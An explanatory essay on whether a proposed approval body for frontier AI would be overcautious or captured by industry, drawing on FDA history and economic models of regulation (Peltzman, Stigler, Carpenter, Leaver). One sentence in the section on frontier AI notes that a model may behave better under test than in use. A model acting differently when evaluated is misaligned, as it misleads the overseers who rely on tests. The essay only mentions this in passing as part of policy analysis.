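# Whether AI regulators would err toward overcaution or toward capture-driven laxity

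## What an approval body does and the two ways it can err

An approval body is a public authority whose permission a firm needs before it may sell or use a product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. Researchers, politicians and some heads of AI companies have proposed a similar authority for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Such a body could err by holding back models that would do more good than harm, or by letting through models that it should have stopped. Scholars of regulation have given reasons to expect each error. Officials tend to take more blame for a disaster than for a delay, which pushes them toward refusal. But the firms they oversee have money, expertise and political allies, which can push officials toward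 approval.

### Permission before sale

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a combination of two powers. The regulator can require a firm to test its product before taking some further step, usually sale, and can then use the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. Either power alone is weaker. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of very large models to report certain test results but gave the government no veto.

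A drug company first tests a molecule on animals, then checks it for basic toxicity in healthy people, then runs trials of safety and efficacy in patients. It sends the results to the regulator in a very large dossier and cannot sell the drug until the regulator approves it. Most of the money goes to the trials and little to the decision itself. A company with other drugs in development has a strong reason to behave well, because the same officials will soon review those too.

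When rules are enforced only after sale, the burden falls instead on the government, which has to find the harm and act on it while the product is on the market. American drug law worked like this between 1906 and 1938. In 1937 the firm S.E. Massengill shipped Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze. The firm had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of AI, recounts that the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the stock, but more than 100 people still died. Congress then required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Advocates of an AI regulator often start from this episode, as Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* does. It is a favourable case for them because a routine toxicity test would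 have detected the poison.

Control over market entry also gives a regulator leverage over firms too rich to be deterred by fines, because a firm denied approval cannot sell its product. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that penalties are little more than a routine business expense for the largest technology companies.

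If a regulator does nothing, a pure approval rule keeps the product off the market, but a deadline for denying approval can let it through. The 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to deny a drug, so a slow review worked in the firm's favour. In 1962, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required firms to show that their drugs were effective.

### The two errors

| Decision | Benefits exceed harms | Harms exceed benefits |
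|---|---|---|
| Approve | Correct approval | Wrongful approval |
| Refuse or delay | Wrongful refusal | Correct refusal |

Delay belongs in the bottom row because approving a drug in three years doesn't help a patient who needs it this year. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) use the statistical terms Type I error for wrongful approval and Type II error for wrongful refusal, and give a drug example of each. Their example of wrongful approval is the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004. An FDA epidemiologist suggested that its use in place of similar drugs had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. Their example of wrongful refusal is the late arrival of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. One critic of the FDA blamed this delay for more than 10,000 American deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting note that he used no rigorous statistical method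 and that they know of no replication.

Any body that decides under uncertainty will make some wrongful refusals and some wrongful approvals. It is overcautious if it consistently makes more wrongful refusals than the public interest warrants, and lax if it consistently makes too many wrongful approvals by the same standard.

The people harmed by a wrongful refusal are usually harder to identify than those harmed by a wrongful approval. A patient who falls ill after taking a bad drug may trace the illness to it and sue. In 1976 the FDA approved a swine flu vaccine that temporarily paralysed a small number of recipients, and *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* describes the press coverage, congressional hearings and damaged careers that follow such mistakes. When a patient dies for want of a drug still under review, the family attributes the death to the disease. The Cato Institute (2016),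 a libertarian think tank, calls such errors "usually a media non-event" and adds that manufacturers, who know what they have lost, hesitate to complain for fear of antagonising the FDA.

The pattern has exceptions. In 1988, more than 1,000 people who knew what disease they were dying of and which treatments they wanted to try protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental AIDS drugs. And the victims of Vioxx were hard to identify because heart attacks are common. The problem came to light only when a trial found that the drug doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Harm from an AI model could be just as hard to trace.

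### Capture and its lookalikes

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say that capture occurs when an industry deliberately turns its regulation, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward its own. Capture comes in degrees, and a weakly captured regulator still does more good than no regulator. They suspect weak capture is fairly common.

Capture also comes in two forms with opposite effects. Corrosive capture weakens rules or their enforcement so that they cost firms less, which leads to wrongful approvals. In entry-barrier capture, established firms favour strict rules that they can afford to meet but newcomers cannot, which leads to wrongful refusals of the newcomers' products. The economist George Stigler and other mid-century theorists had entry barriers in mind, while the alarm in recent decades over oil spills and bank failures has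 mostly been about corrosive capture. A captured approval body for AI might therefore look strict, and be strict mainly toward small developers.

Deference and understaffing can produce similar results without capture. An official may defer to a firm's engineers because they know the product better than anyone in government. This can be sensible or a bad mistake, whether or not anyone lobbied for it. A regulator may also have too few staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that five years after the FDA's 2008 drug approvals, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies. A shortage of staff, too much trust or industry pressure could each explain that figure.

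Selective enforcement is a separate problem, in which a regulator's strictness towards a firm depends on the firm's standing with those in power. The Cato Institute (2026) expects an AI approval body to punish politically disfavoured companies. The industry as a whole gains nothing from that, and the body could make both errors at once by refusing one firm's sound model while approving a favoured rival's dangerous one.

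### Why bias is hard to measure

Knowing that an approval body refuses a third of applications isn't enough to tell whether it is too strict. That depends on how a regulator with good judgement would have decided the same applications.

Let *p* be the probability, on the available evidence, that a product does net harm. Let *H* be the loss from approving a harmful product and *B* the loss from refusing a beneficial one. Refusal is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, that is, when *p* exceeds *B*/(*B* + *H*). If *H* is nine times *B*, the cut-off is 10%. A body that follows this rule will refuse products with an 11% chance of net harm. Almost nine in ten of those refusals will be wrongful, but the body is not overcautious. It will also approve products with a 9% chance of net harm. About one in eleven of these will do net harm, so an accident among them does not show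 that the body is lax.

A regulator judges only the products that firms choose to submit. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does and applies only if it thinks approval is likely enough. A strict regulator may therefore refuse few applications, because firms with weak products don't apply, while a lenient regulator attracts them. The regulator in the model can deter firms from submitting the worst products but cannot screen out products just below its standard.

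Who benefits from a regulation is also a poor guide to whether the regulator is captured. Stigler advised scholars to infer a regulation's purpose from its winners, but *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator over which no firm has political influence and finds that it would still approve familiar firms' products faster, simply because it is less uncertain about them. This holds even when the familiar firm has a worse than average safety reputation. Large drug companies do get quicker approvals, but either capture or honest caution could explain this.

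In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because he expected it to adopt the railroads' view as it got older. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter shows only what one interested party expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

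Carpenter and Moss's test for capture has three parts: a refutable account of the public interest in the case, a shift of policy away from that interest and toward the industry, and intentional industry action that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, finds this test very demanding because the public interest is so hard to identify. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the statute as the benchmark, since Congress passed it and the president signed it. This helps when an agency strays from its mandate, but not when the industry shaped the statute, which Carpenter and Moss also count as capture.

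Some kinds of evidence can help show which way an approval body errs. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo weighed the harms of both errors and concluded that trials of pancreatic cancer drugs should tolerate a 27.9% chance of passing a useless drug, rather than the customary 2.5%. Studies can also compare officials who judge the same or similar cases, so that differences between applicants don't explain differences in their verdicts. For capture, internal messages and meeting records can show what a firm asked for and what changed afterwards. Later outcomes are useful but one-sided, because approved products leave a record of harm, while a refused product leaves none unless another country approves it.

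### Where frontier AI fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell ask whether AI meets the conditions that make approval workable for drugs. A drug is a molecule that is the same in every pill. Regulators know who makes it and can see that trials are under way. They also know most of what can go wrong, and have established measurements for liver damage, for example.

A frontier model is harder to define than a drug. Developers and their customers train it further on new data or embed it in software that lets it do more, and either change can alter the risk. An approval body would have to decide when a changed model needs fresh approval and how far test results for one version apply to the next. The Biden order set its threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. The AI Now Institute objected that this excluded every model then in operation and ignored the setting in which people use a model.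 A model can also pose a danger before release. Few thieves would want a failed drug, but someone could steal a finished model from its developer's servers, so an approval body might need a veto over training as well as release.

People can name some harms AI might cause but cannot assign them a probability, and there are other harms nobody has yet imagined. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, but they mostly try what they can think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better under test than in use. Without an agreed value for *p*, a regulator cannot locate the cut-off above, and critics on either side cannot prove that the regulator missed it.

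The harms may also spread across borders and to people who never used the model. A strict regulator in one country achieves less if developers can build elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common minimum rules matter far more for AI than for medicine.

They rank enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles to approval regulation of AI, but they do not call it impossible. Large training runs need data centres, which governments could monitor. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop alongside pharmacology and statistics. They concede that with a slow approach, the gravest harms could arrive before the learning is done.

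### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

The idea predates today's models. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, argued that criminal and tort law would not cope with complex algorithms and that certain classes of them should need an agency's approval before sale. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, proposed an FDA-like regime at a congressional hearing in 2023. *Certified Safe* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the supporters of approval regulation. The paper's own design borrows from the FAA. A developer would need authorisation before any training run above a computing threshold. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and the experiments to meet them. The developer could release the model only after passing.

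In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that new AI models should be released after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, commended the reported plan to screen models in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). According to Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026), the draft order that followed was voluntary and expressly ruled out licensing, and the president postponed it.

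Opponents of AI licensing and mandatory vetting make different arguments. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* points out that the United States has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as software or computers. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, expects mandatory vetting to add little security and to harm innovation and competition.

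*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) makes the fullest case against an approval body, based mainly on the harm from wrongful refusal. It argues that delaying a general-purpose model holds back medicine, cybersecurity and much else at once, and that nobody counts the losses. It adds that start-ups, unlike large firms, cannot survive a long review, and that a veto over software that produces speech may breach the First Amendment. It also compares the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to reach registration with the 10 to 15 months an AI model stays current. That comparison exaggerates the problem because the drug figure includes discovery and trials, but even a review of a few months would use up a good part of a model's useful life.

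More proposals have followed. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) raised the possibility that the industry and the administration might instead settle on the model of FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. In October, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, endorsed FDA-style approval (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). In remarks carried by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), he said that drug makers spend about a billion dollars to convince the FDA and that AI companies should face at least that requirement. On 4 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published its proposed *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent safety tests before use or deployment and ban the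 most dangerous systems.

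## Why theories of regulators' incentives predict opposite errors

Economists who expect regulators to be overcautious and economists who expect them to be lax both assume that officials care about their own careers and reputations as well as the public. They disagree about whose anger officials fear. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, has contributed to both traditions, with a 1973 study of what drug regulation cost patients and a 1976 theory of how interest groups compete for a regulator's favour.

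### Blame for visible victims

Milton Friedman made the best-known case for expecting overcaution in *Free to Choose* (1980), written with Rose Friedman. American Experiment's *Milton Friedman on the FDA* reprints the passage. He argues that an FDA official who approves a drug that kills people will be named in the newspapers. If the official refuses a drug that would have saved as many, the manufacturer will protest, but the public will put that down to greed, and the patients who might have lived will not be there to complain. Friedman thought that even well-meaning officials would therefore turn down good drugs. He called the agency's regulation "counterproductive", according to *Quotations*, a collection of economists' views on the FDA.

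Peltzman and the policy analyst Dale Gieringer tried to estimate how much delay harmed patients, while the economist Alexander Tabarrok has traced the delay to officials' incentives. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* raises the question of how many people died waiting for each new drug that will save lives. When the article appeared, the FDA generally took two to three years to review an application.

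Officials can also win praise for withholding approval. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, never approved thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* recounts that President Kennedy gave her an award for this in 1962. The episode also helped persuade Congress to widen the FDA's powers that year. By contrast, an official who approves a good drug a year early saves people who will never know they were in danger.

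Henry Miller led the FDA team that reviewed a genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. He says the team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. In a passage quoted in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, he says his supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, fearing how such a quick approval would look if anything went wrong. Miller adds, in an article for the Hoover Institution, that he persuaded the supervisor's boss to sign while the supervisor was on holiday. This is one story from a critic of the agency, and it only partly supports the idea that fear of blame delays approval, because the boss could have expected much the same blame and approved the drug anyway.

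### The arithmetic of blame

On the rule given earlier, society should approve a product when its probability of net harm, *p*, is below *B*/(*B* + *H*), where *B* is the loss from a wrongful refusal and *H* the loss from a wrongful approval. An official may feel only part of either loss. Let *b* be the share of lost benefits that reaches the official, whether through complaints, press coverage or conscience, and let *h* be the share of harms. The official then expects to feel *phH* after approving and (1 − *p*)*bB* after refusing, and so approves when

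*p* < *bB*/(*bB* + *hH*).

If *B* and *H* are both 100, society's cut-off is 50%. The cut-off falls to 10/110, or about 9%, for an official who feels all of the harms but a tenth of the lost benefits, and rises to 100/110, or about 91%, for one who feels all of the lost benefits but a tenth of the harms. The last column of the table gives the cut-offs for a product whose possible harm is nine times its possible benefit.

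| Share of lost benefits felt (*b*) | Share of harms felt (*h*) | Cut-off if *H* = *B* | Cut-off if *H* = 9*B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 91% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 10% |

Differences this large lead to serious mistakes. With *B* = *H* = 100, a product with a 30% chance of harm is worth 70 − 30 = 40 on average, but an official who feels only a tenth of the lost benefits weighs 7 in benefits against 30 in harms and refuses it. A product with a 70% chance of harm loses 40 on average, but an official who feels only a tenth of the harms weighs 30 in benefits against 7 in harms and approves it.

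Only the ratio of *b* to *h* affects where an official draws the line. An official who feels only a tenth of both losses still draws it in the right place. To predict overcaution, a theorist must therefore show that officials feel a larger share of the harm from bad products than of the benefit from good ones, not just that they gain little from good ones.

Firms complain about refusals whether or not their products are any good. If a complaint imposes a penalty *c* on the official, the cut-off becomes (*bB* + *c*)/(*bB* + *hH*). For the official whose cut-off was 9%, a penalty of 45 raises it to 50%, where society would want it. A larger penalty raises it further, so industry pressure can correct a regulator's overcaution, but too much of it makes the regulator lax.

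The prediction therefore depends on who complains and whose harm can be traced. Friedman's official has a low *b* because patients cannot tell that a drug they never received would have saved them, and a high *h* because doctors can often trace injuries to a harmful drug. Organised patients who know which drug they want raise *b*. *h* stays low when a product slightly increases the rate of a common illness.

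Incentives do not explain everything officials do. Econlib (2016) discusses Richard Pazdur, who oversaw cancer drugs at the FDA and became quicker to approve risky new treatments during the three years his wife was ill with cancer. In 2014 he approved an ovarian cancer drug against the wishes of an expert panel. The article concludes that incentives do not explain this change, although its author usually explains behaviour by them. A defender of the theory could answer that *b* includes sympathy as well as blame, and that an official who first felt the harm of delay at home had not been feeling it at work. But then *b* depends on who holds the post, and the theory can no longer predict an agency's bias from the job alone.

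### Concentrated interests and capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. He put the cost of America's oil import quotas at $5 billion or more a year, or roughly $25 per American. That was too little to make most people study the policy, let alone campaign against it, while the oil companies had strong reason to do both. In an essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), Peltzman explains that consumers are "rationally ignorant" because learning about a regulation takes more effort than the savings are worth, and that a small group of producers also finds it easier to organise.

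Stigler argued that the oil industry wanted quotas rather than cash because a subsidy would attract new refiners, who would take a share of it. He inferred that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry, which is the entry-barrier form of capture. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

His main statistical evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. The limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where rail hauls were longer and so less exposed to competition from trucks, and where roads were better. Together these factors explained half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern looks more like a contest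 between railways and farmers than like control by one industry. Road quality could also have mattered without any industry influence, because heavy trucks damage poor roads.

In Peltzman's 1976 theory, which centres on this kind of contest, a regulator sets the price that wins it the most political support. A higher price gains support from producers and loses it among consumers, so the regulator raises the price until a further increase would lose as much support as it gained. Firms do better than under competition but worse than a monopolist would. By the same reasoning, an approval body would give a powerful firm some of the leniency it wanted, but less where potential victims had organised.

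The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by who gains and who pays. When a few people gain and the costs are spread thinly over everyone else, he expected "client politics", in which the beneficiaries deal with officials and meet little opposition. He expected "entrepreneurial politics" when many people gain a little and a few firms pay, so that a rule passes only if a campaigner or politician rouses the public, often after a scandal. An approval body could go through both, because public anger after a disaster may create it, and the firms may be the only ones still following its work once the anger fades.

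In a 1991 model, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explained why a firm might pay its regulator to stay silent. Suppose a firm's costs are either 80 or 100 and only the firm knows which. A legislature that needs the firm to stay in business pays it 100, so a low-cost firm keeps 20. If the regulator finds proof that costs are low, as it sometimes does, the firm would offer up to 20 for its silence, in money or in favours such as a future job. The legislature can respond by rewarding the regulator for reporting what it finds, or by changing the payment scheme so that the firm has less to hide. For a body that approves products, the hidden fact might be a bad test result. The firm has more influence over the regulator if the regulator can learn about the product only from the firm.

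*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews this approach alongside other channels of influence, including revolving doors between agencies and industry, lobbying by supplying information, and coercion. An industry can use most of these without offering a bribe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, calls Stigler's general claim false. His essay in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues lists rules that the regulated industry plainly did not acquire. One is the 2014 requirement for rear-view cameras in new cars, which carmakers strongly opposed and officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. Daniel Carpenter, whose work on drug approval appears above, adds in the same collection that the drug companies with the most to gain from the 1938 and 1962 laws fought both. In the decade or so after Stigler wrote, the United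 States dismantled much of the regulation that kept new competitors out of trucking, airlines and other industries. Cary Coglianese, another contributor, doubts that a theory in which established firms use regulation to keep out rivals can explain this.

Peltzman concedes much of this. He now separates the creation of a regulator, which industries often resist, from its operation, in which they usually play a prominent part. On this view, a company's opposition to a proposed AI regulator is weak evidence of how much influence the company would have over it once it existed. Rules that firms did not want can still help the largest of them. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer but imposed administrative costs that led many smaller banks to leave the market.

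Moss and Carpenter conclude that compelling evidence no longer supports the older and more extreme diagnoses of capture. Sunstein suggests that researchers look instead at where officials get their beliefs. He uses "epistemic capture" for cases in which officials face no threats or promises but hold false or incomplete beliefs. An official who hears mainly from the industry could end up this way, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from sensible deference.

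### Officials who fear a firm's complaints

A firm can also sway officials by threatening to embarrass them. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models a regulator who wants to decide well but also wants future employers or professional peers to think her able. She regulates an electricity company whose costs are either low or high. She should cut its prices if costs are low and leave them alone if costs are high. She has some evidence about the costs, and able regulators read such evidence more accurately. The company knows its costs and warns her that it will publicise any mistake that hurts it and keep quiet about any mistake in its favour.

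Suppose that able regulators read the evidence correctly 90% of the time and less able ones 60%, and that there are equal numbers of each. If they all follow their evidence, an observer who sees a tough decision turn out right will put the chance that the regulator is able at 60%. If the tough decision turns out wrong, the figure falls to 20%. The observer learns nothing from a generous decision, so the figure stays at 50%. A less able regulator with evidence of low costs can therefore expect a rating of 44% if she is tough (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%) and 50% if she is generous. If she cares enough about her reputation, she will sometimes ignore her evidence and leave prices alone. She won't always do so, because if less able regulators were never tough, a tough decision would prove that a regulator was able. An able regulator can expect 56% from being tough, so she follows her evidence.

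So the company gets too many generous decisions without paying anyone. The bias reverses if critics expose only the generous mistakes, because less able regulators then make tough decisions to avoid being exposed. Friedman's drug official is in much the same position. The bias disappears if outsiders learn the quality of every decision, or of none.

Leaver tested the model on the state commissions that regulate American electricity prices. Commissioners with long terms have less reason to worry about their next job, so under the model they should hold more price reviews when companies' costs are falling. She compared this with a version of capture theory in which long terms give firms time to build corrupt relationships, so longer terms should lead to fewer reviews.

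The working-paper version, Leaver (2007), covers 99 companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Lengthening terms from five years to six was associated with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the yearly chance of a review. The rise was 12 points where costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most. Each extra year was also associated with household prices about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. In the five states that changed their terms, mostly by shortening them, the share of companies facing a new review fell from 64% to 5% over the period, compared with a fall from 57% to 25% in states that kept long terms. This comparison is consistent with the main results, but only five states changed their terms.

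Reviews dropped as soon as states cut terms, before commissioners could have lost any experience, so Leaver argues that longer terms did not increase reviews merely by giving commissioners more time to learn the job. The records often omit whether the company or the commission asked for a review, which weakens the evidence. But companies usually ask for one to raise prices, so the lower household prices suggest that the commissions asked for the extra reviews.

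These results count against the kind of capture that grows as officials and firms get to know each other, but they do not show that the companies lacked influence. A company that threatens to embarrass a regulator is deliberately shifting policy toward its own interest, which is close to what Carpenter and Moss mean by capture. Leaver also accepts that firms might have turned to bribery if terms had been longer or officials had cared less about their reputations, and she does not recommend jobs for life.

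### Caution that favours familiar firms

Carpenter's 2004 model, in which familiar firms get faster approval without any political influence, starts from a regulator that guards its reputation for protecting consumers. Real agencies can recall a bad drug, but the regulator in the model cannot. Carpenter leaves recalls out because observers would conclude from a recall that the regulator had made a mistake, so its reputation would not recover. Each further month of trial data before approval makes the regulator's estimate of the drug's danger more reliable, so waiting has some value even for a regulator with no particular dislike of risk.

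The regulator approves a drug once its estimated danger falls to a threshold, which equals the political payoff from approval minus the value of waiting for more evidence. Suppose the payoff is 10, on the same scale as the danger, and waiting for more evidence is worth 4 for a newcomer's drug but 1 for a drug from a firm whose earlier products the regulator knows well. The threshold is then 6 for the newcomer's drug and 9 for the familiar firm's, so the regulator would approve a familiar firm's drug with an estimated danger of 8 but make a newcomer's drug at 7 wait.

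The payoff also depends on patients, who in the model press for approval when they have no treatment and stop once they have a drug that helps them. The first drug for a disease therefore tends to be approved faster than later ones, sometimes even when the later ones are better. Large firms benefit because they are often first into a new market. Carpenter illustrates the patients' behaviour with AIDS. Protesters swamped the FDA's headquarters while the agency was reviewing the drug ddI. Angry at the high price of another drug, AZT, they chained themselves to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, and the manufacturer cut the price from $8,000 to $6,400. They blamed the FDA for delay but not for high prices, even though regulation can also raise prices.

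Carpenter's account and capture theory make different, testable predictions. If familiarity explains the advantage of large firms, that advantage should shrink or vanish among firms with the same number of past applications. On Carpenter's account, the advantage of being first should also depend on how well patients have organised, whereas capture theory would link it to how well manufacturers have organised. In his later essay for the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Carpenter reports that the FDA's behaviour fits his model far better than Stigler's.

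The model assumes a fixed flow of applications, although a strict regulator discourages some firms from applying. It also assumes the regulator has a perfect memory, although experienced staff leave. Carpenter suspects that staff turnover could help large firms even more, because new officials will already know them by name. The model does not rule out capture, and a firm with political influence would gain extra from arriving first.

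A regulator like Carpenter's could be overcautious toward newcomers and lax toward firms it knows. Waiting for better evidence can be worthwhile, but a delay is an error when the regulator is protecting its reputation and the public would be better off with an earlier decision.

### Five conditions on which the predictions part

| Condition | Overcaution is likelier if | Laxity is likelier if |
|---|---|---|
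| Traceable harm | People can trace an injury to the product and to the official who approved it | The harm is delayed, thinly spread or easy to blame on something else |
| Who complains | Victims and their allies are loud, and people who would have benefited are silent | Firms or eager users are loud, and potential victims are silent |
| Who holds the knowledge | The regulator is unsure about the product but can insist on more evidence | The regulator has to take the firm's word |
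| What politicians want | They fear taking the blame for a disaster | They want growth, lower prices or a lead over rival countries |
| Result of inaction | The product stays off the market | The product goes on sale or stays there |

A regulator's ignorance can lead to overcaution or to laxity. Carpenter's regulator waits when it knows little, because it can wait and the firm must supply the missing evidence. In Laffont and Tirole's approach, influence is valuable to the firm because the firm knows things the regulator doesn't. A regulator that cannot check the firm's claims and has no time to ask for more information will tend to defer to the firm, even if nobody has lobbied for it.

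What politicians want can change while the interest groups stay the same. In 1970–71, Peltzman worked on a White House plan to bring more competition to trucking and railways. Truck companies and their unionised drivers lobbied hard against it, while the railways and shippers who stood to gain did little. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, told the planners that most members had truckers and a union branch in their districts, and the plan failed. By 1975 Ford was president, inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and a bankrupt railway was costing the government billions. He made deregulation his economic advisers' top priority, and within five years every item in the earlier plan was law.

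An agency could be lax for years and then become overcautious within months of a disaster, because a disaster can change several conditions at once. Before it, the harm may be hypothetical and the firm may be the only party that complains. Afterwards, there are identifiable victims, and politicians want to know who signed the approval.

Which way a timid official errs depends on what happens when the official does nothing. In the electricity commissions Leaver studied, officials who wanted to avoid notice did nothing, and the company kept its high prices. A drug reviewer who does nothing keeps a drug off the market, so the same wish to avoid notice hurts the firm. Lawmakers can choose the result of inaction when they write the statute, by deciding whether an unanswered application counts as a refusal or an approval.

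## Drug approval at the US Food and Drug Administration

The 1938 drug act let a company sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 effectively ended this automatic approval, so a reviewer who does nothing now keeps the drug off the market. Within a decade critics were arguing that the agency had become too strict, though by the 2000s others thought it had become too quick to approve drugs.

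### The 1962 amendments

Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, but the company that hoped to sell it had already given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets as an experimental drug. About 20,000 patients received it, and their doctors did not have to tell them it was experimental. Women who took these tablets early in pregnancy gave birth to ten babies with deformities, according to Seidman, in *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?*

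The amendments brought such testing under the FDA's control. Before trying a drug on people, a company must send the agency its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the human trials. Participants generally have to consent. Phase 1 trials usually involve a few dozen healthy volunteers, Phase 2 trials up to a few hundred patients, and Phase 3 trials hundreds or thousands of patients. In Phase 3, researchers normally assign patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment.

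The company applies for approval only after that. The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies, which the FDA long took to mean two successful trials. Before 1962, much of the evidence consisted of testimonials from doctors.

The company runs the trials, so it learns about the drug before the agency does, but it must hand over the data, and the agency can require more. Applications grew longer as a result. The drug maker Parke-Davis, for example, submitted 27 pages for an adrenaline product in 1938, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

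### Peltzman's missing drugs

In a 1973 study, Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient nobody has sold before. Companies introduced about 42 a year in the US between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 amendments, Peltzman measured how introductions had followed demand for medicine between 1948 and 1962, using measures such as prescriptions and spending on doctors, and projected that relationship forward. Actual introductions fell far short of the projection, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

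Losing these drugs would matter only if some of them worked. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had led doctors to prescribe useless drugs, demand would have fallen as doctors learned that the drugs didn't work. He found little difference between demand soon after launch and demand four years later. Ratings by hospitals, state welfare panels and the American Medical Association's drug council also suggested that fewer than a tenth of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962.

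Peltzman estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year by avoiding ineffective drugs. But they lost $300 million to $400 million a year from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because weaker competition raised prices. The net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year. He was more tentative about safety. He thought the amendments had so far neither made drugs much safer nor held back any extraordinary advance. Still, he thought patients would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster progress.

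At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman replied that he was not a pharmacologist and that his estimate depended as much on drugs companies had never developed, which nobody could name. FDA officials testified that they could not put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. They also argued that the number of important new drugs had held steady, though Peltzman later found a significant change in an unpublished version of the agency's own list.

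Nelson had a better objection to measuring a drug's worth by demand. Doctors choose the drugs but do not pay for them, and they often rely on the manufacturer for information, so a useless drug could sell well for years.

Peltzman's projection also attributes to the law the effects of anything else that changed after 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list other possible causes: researchers may have already made the easier discoveries, thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more careful without any new law, and better toxicology would have made testing more expensive anyway. All of these would have affected Britain too, but Britain did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. The paper therefore compares how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research spending.

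| Period | United States (1966–70 = 100) | Britain (1966–70 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Over the 1960s, output per dollar fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. It then fell faster in Britain, which had tightened its own rules. In a fuller statistical analysis, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the amendments multiplied the cost of each new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase. They chose assumptions that would understate the effect, such as attributing none of Britain's decline to the safety reviews it introduced in 1963. The British figures cover only two years before the American law changed, so the British baseline is uncertain.

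Peltzman was therefore probably right that the law reduced innovation, but he probably overstated its effect by blaming it for the whole decline. Whether the FDA was overcautious is harder to say, because some of the extra cost went toward evidence that doctors and patients needed.

### Drugs that Britain had first

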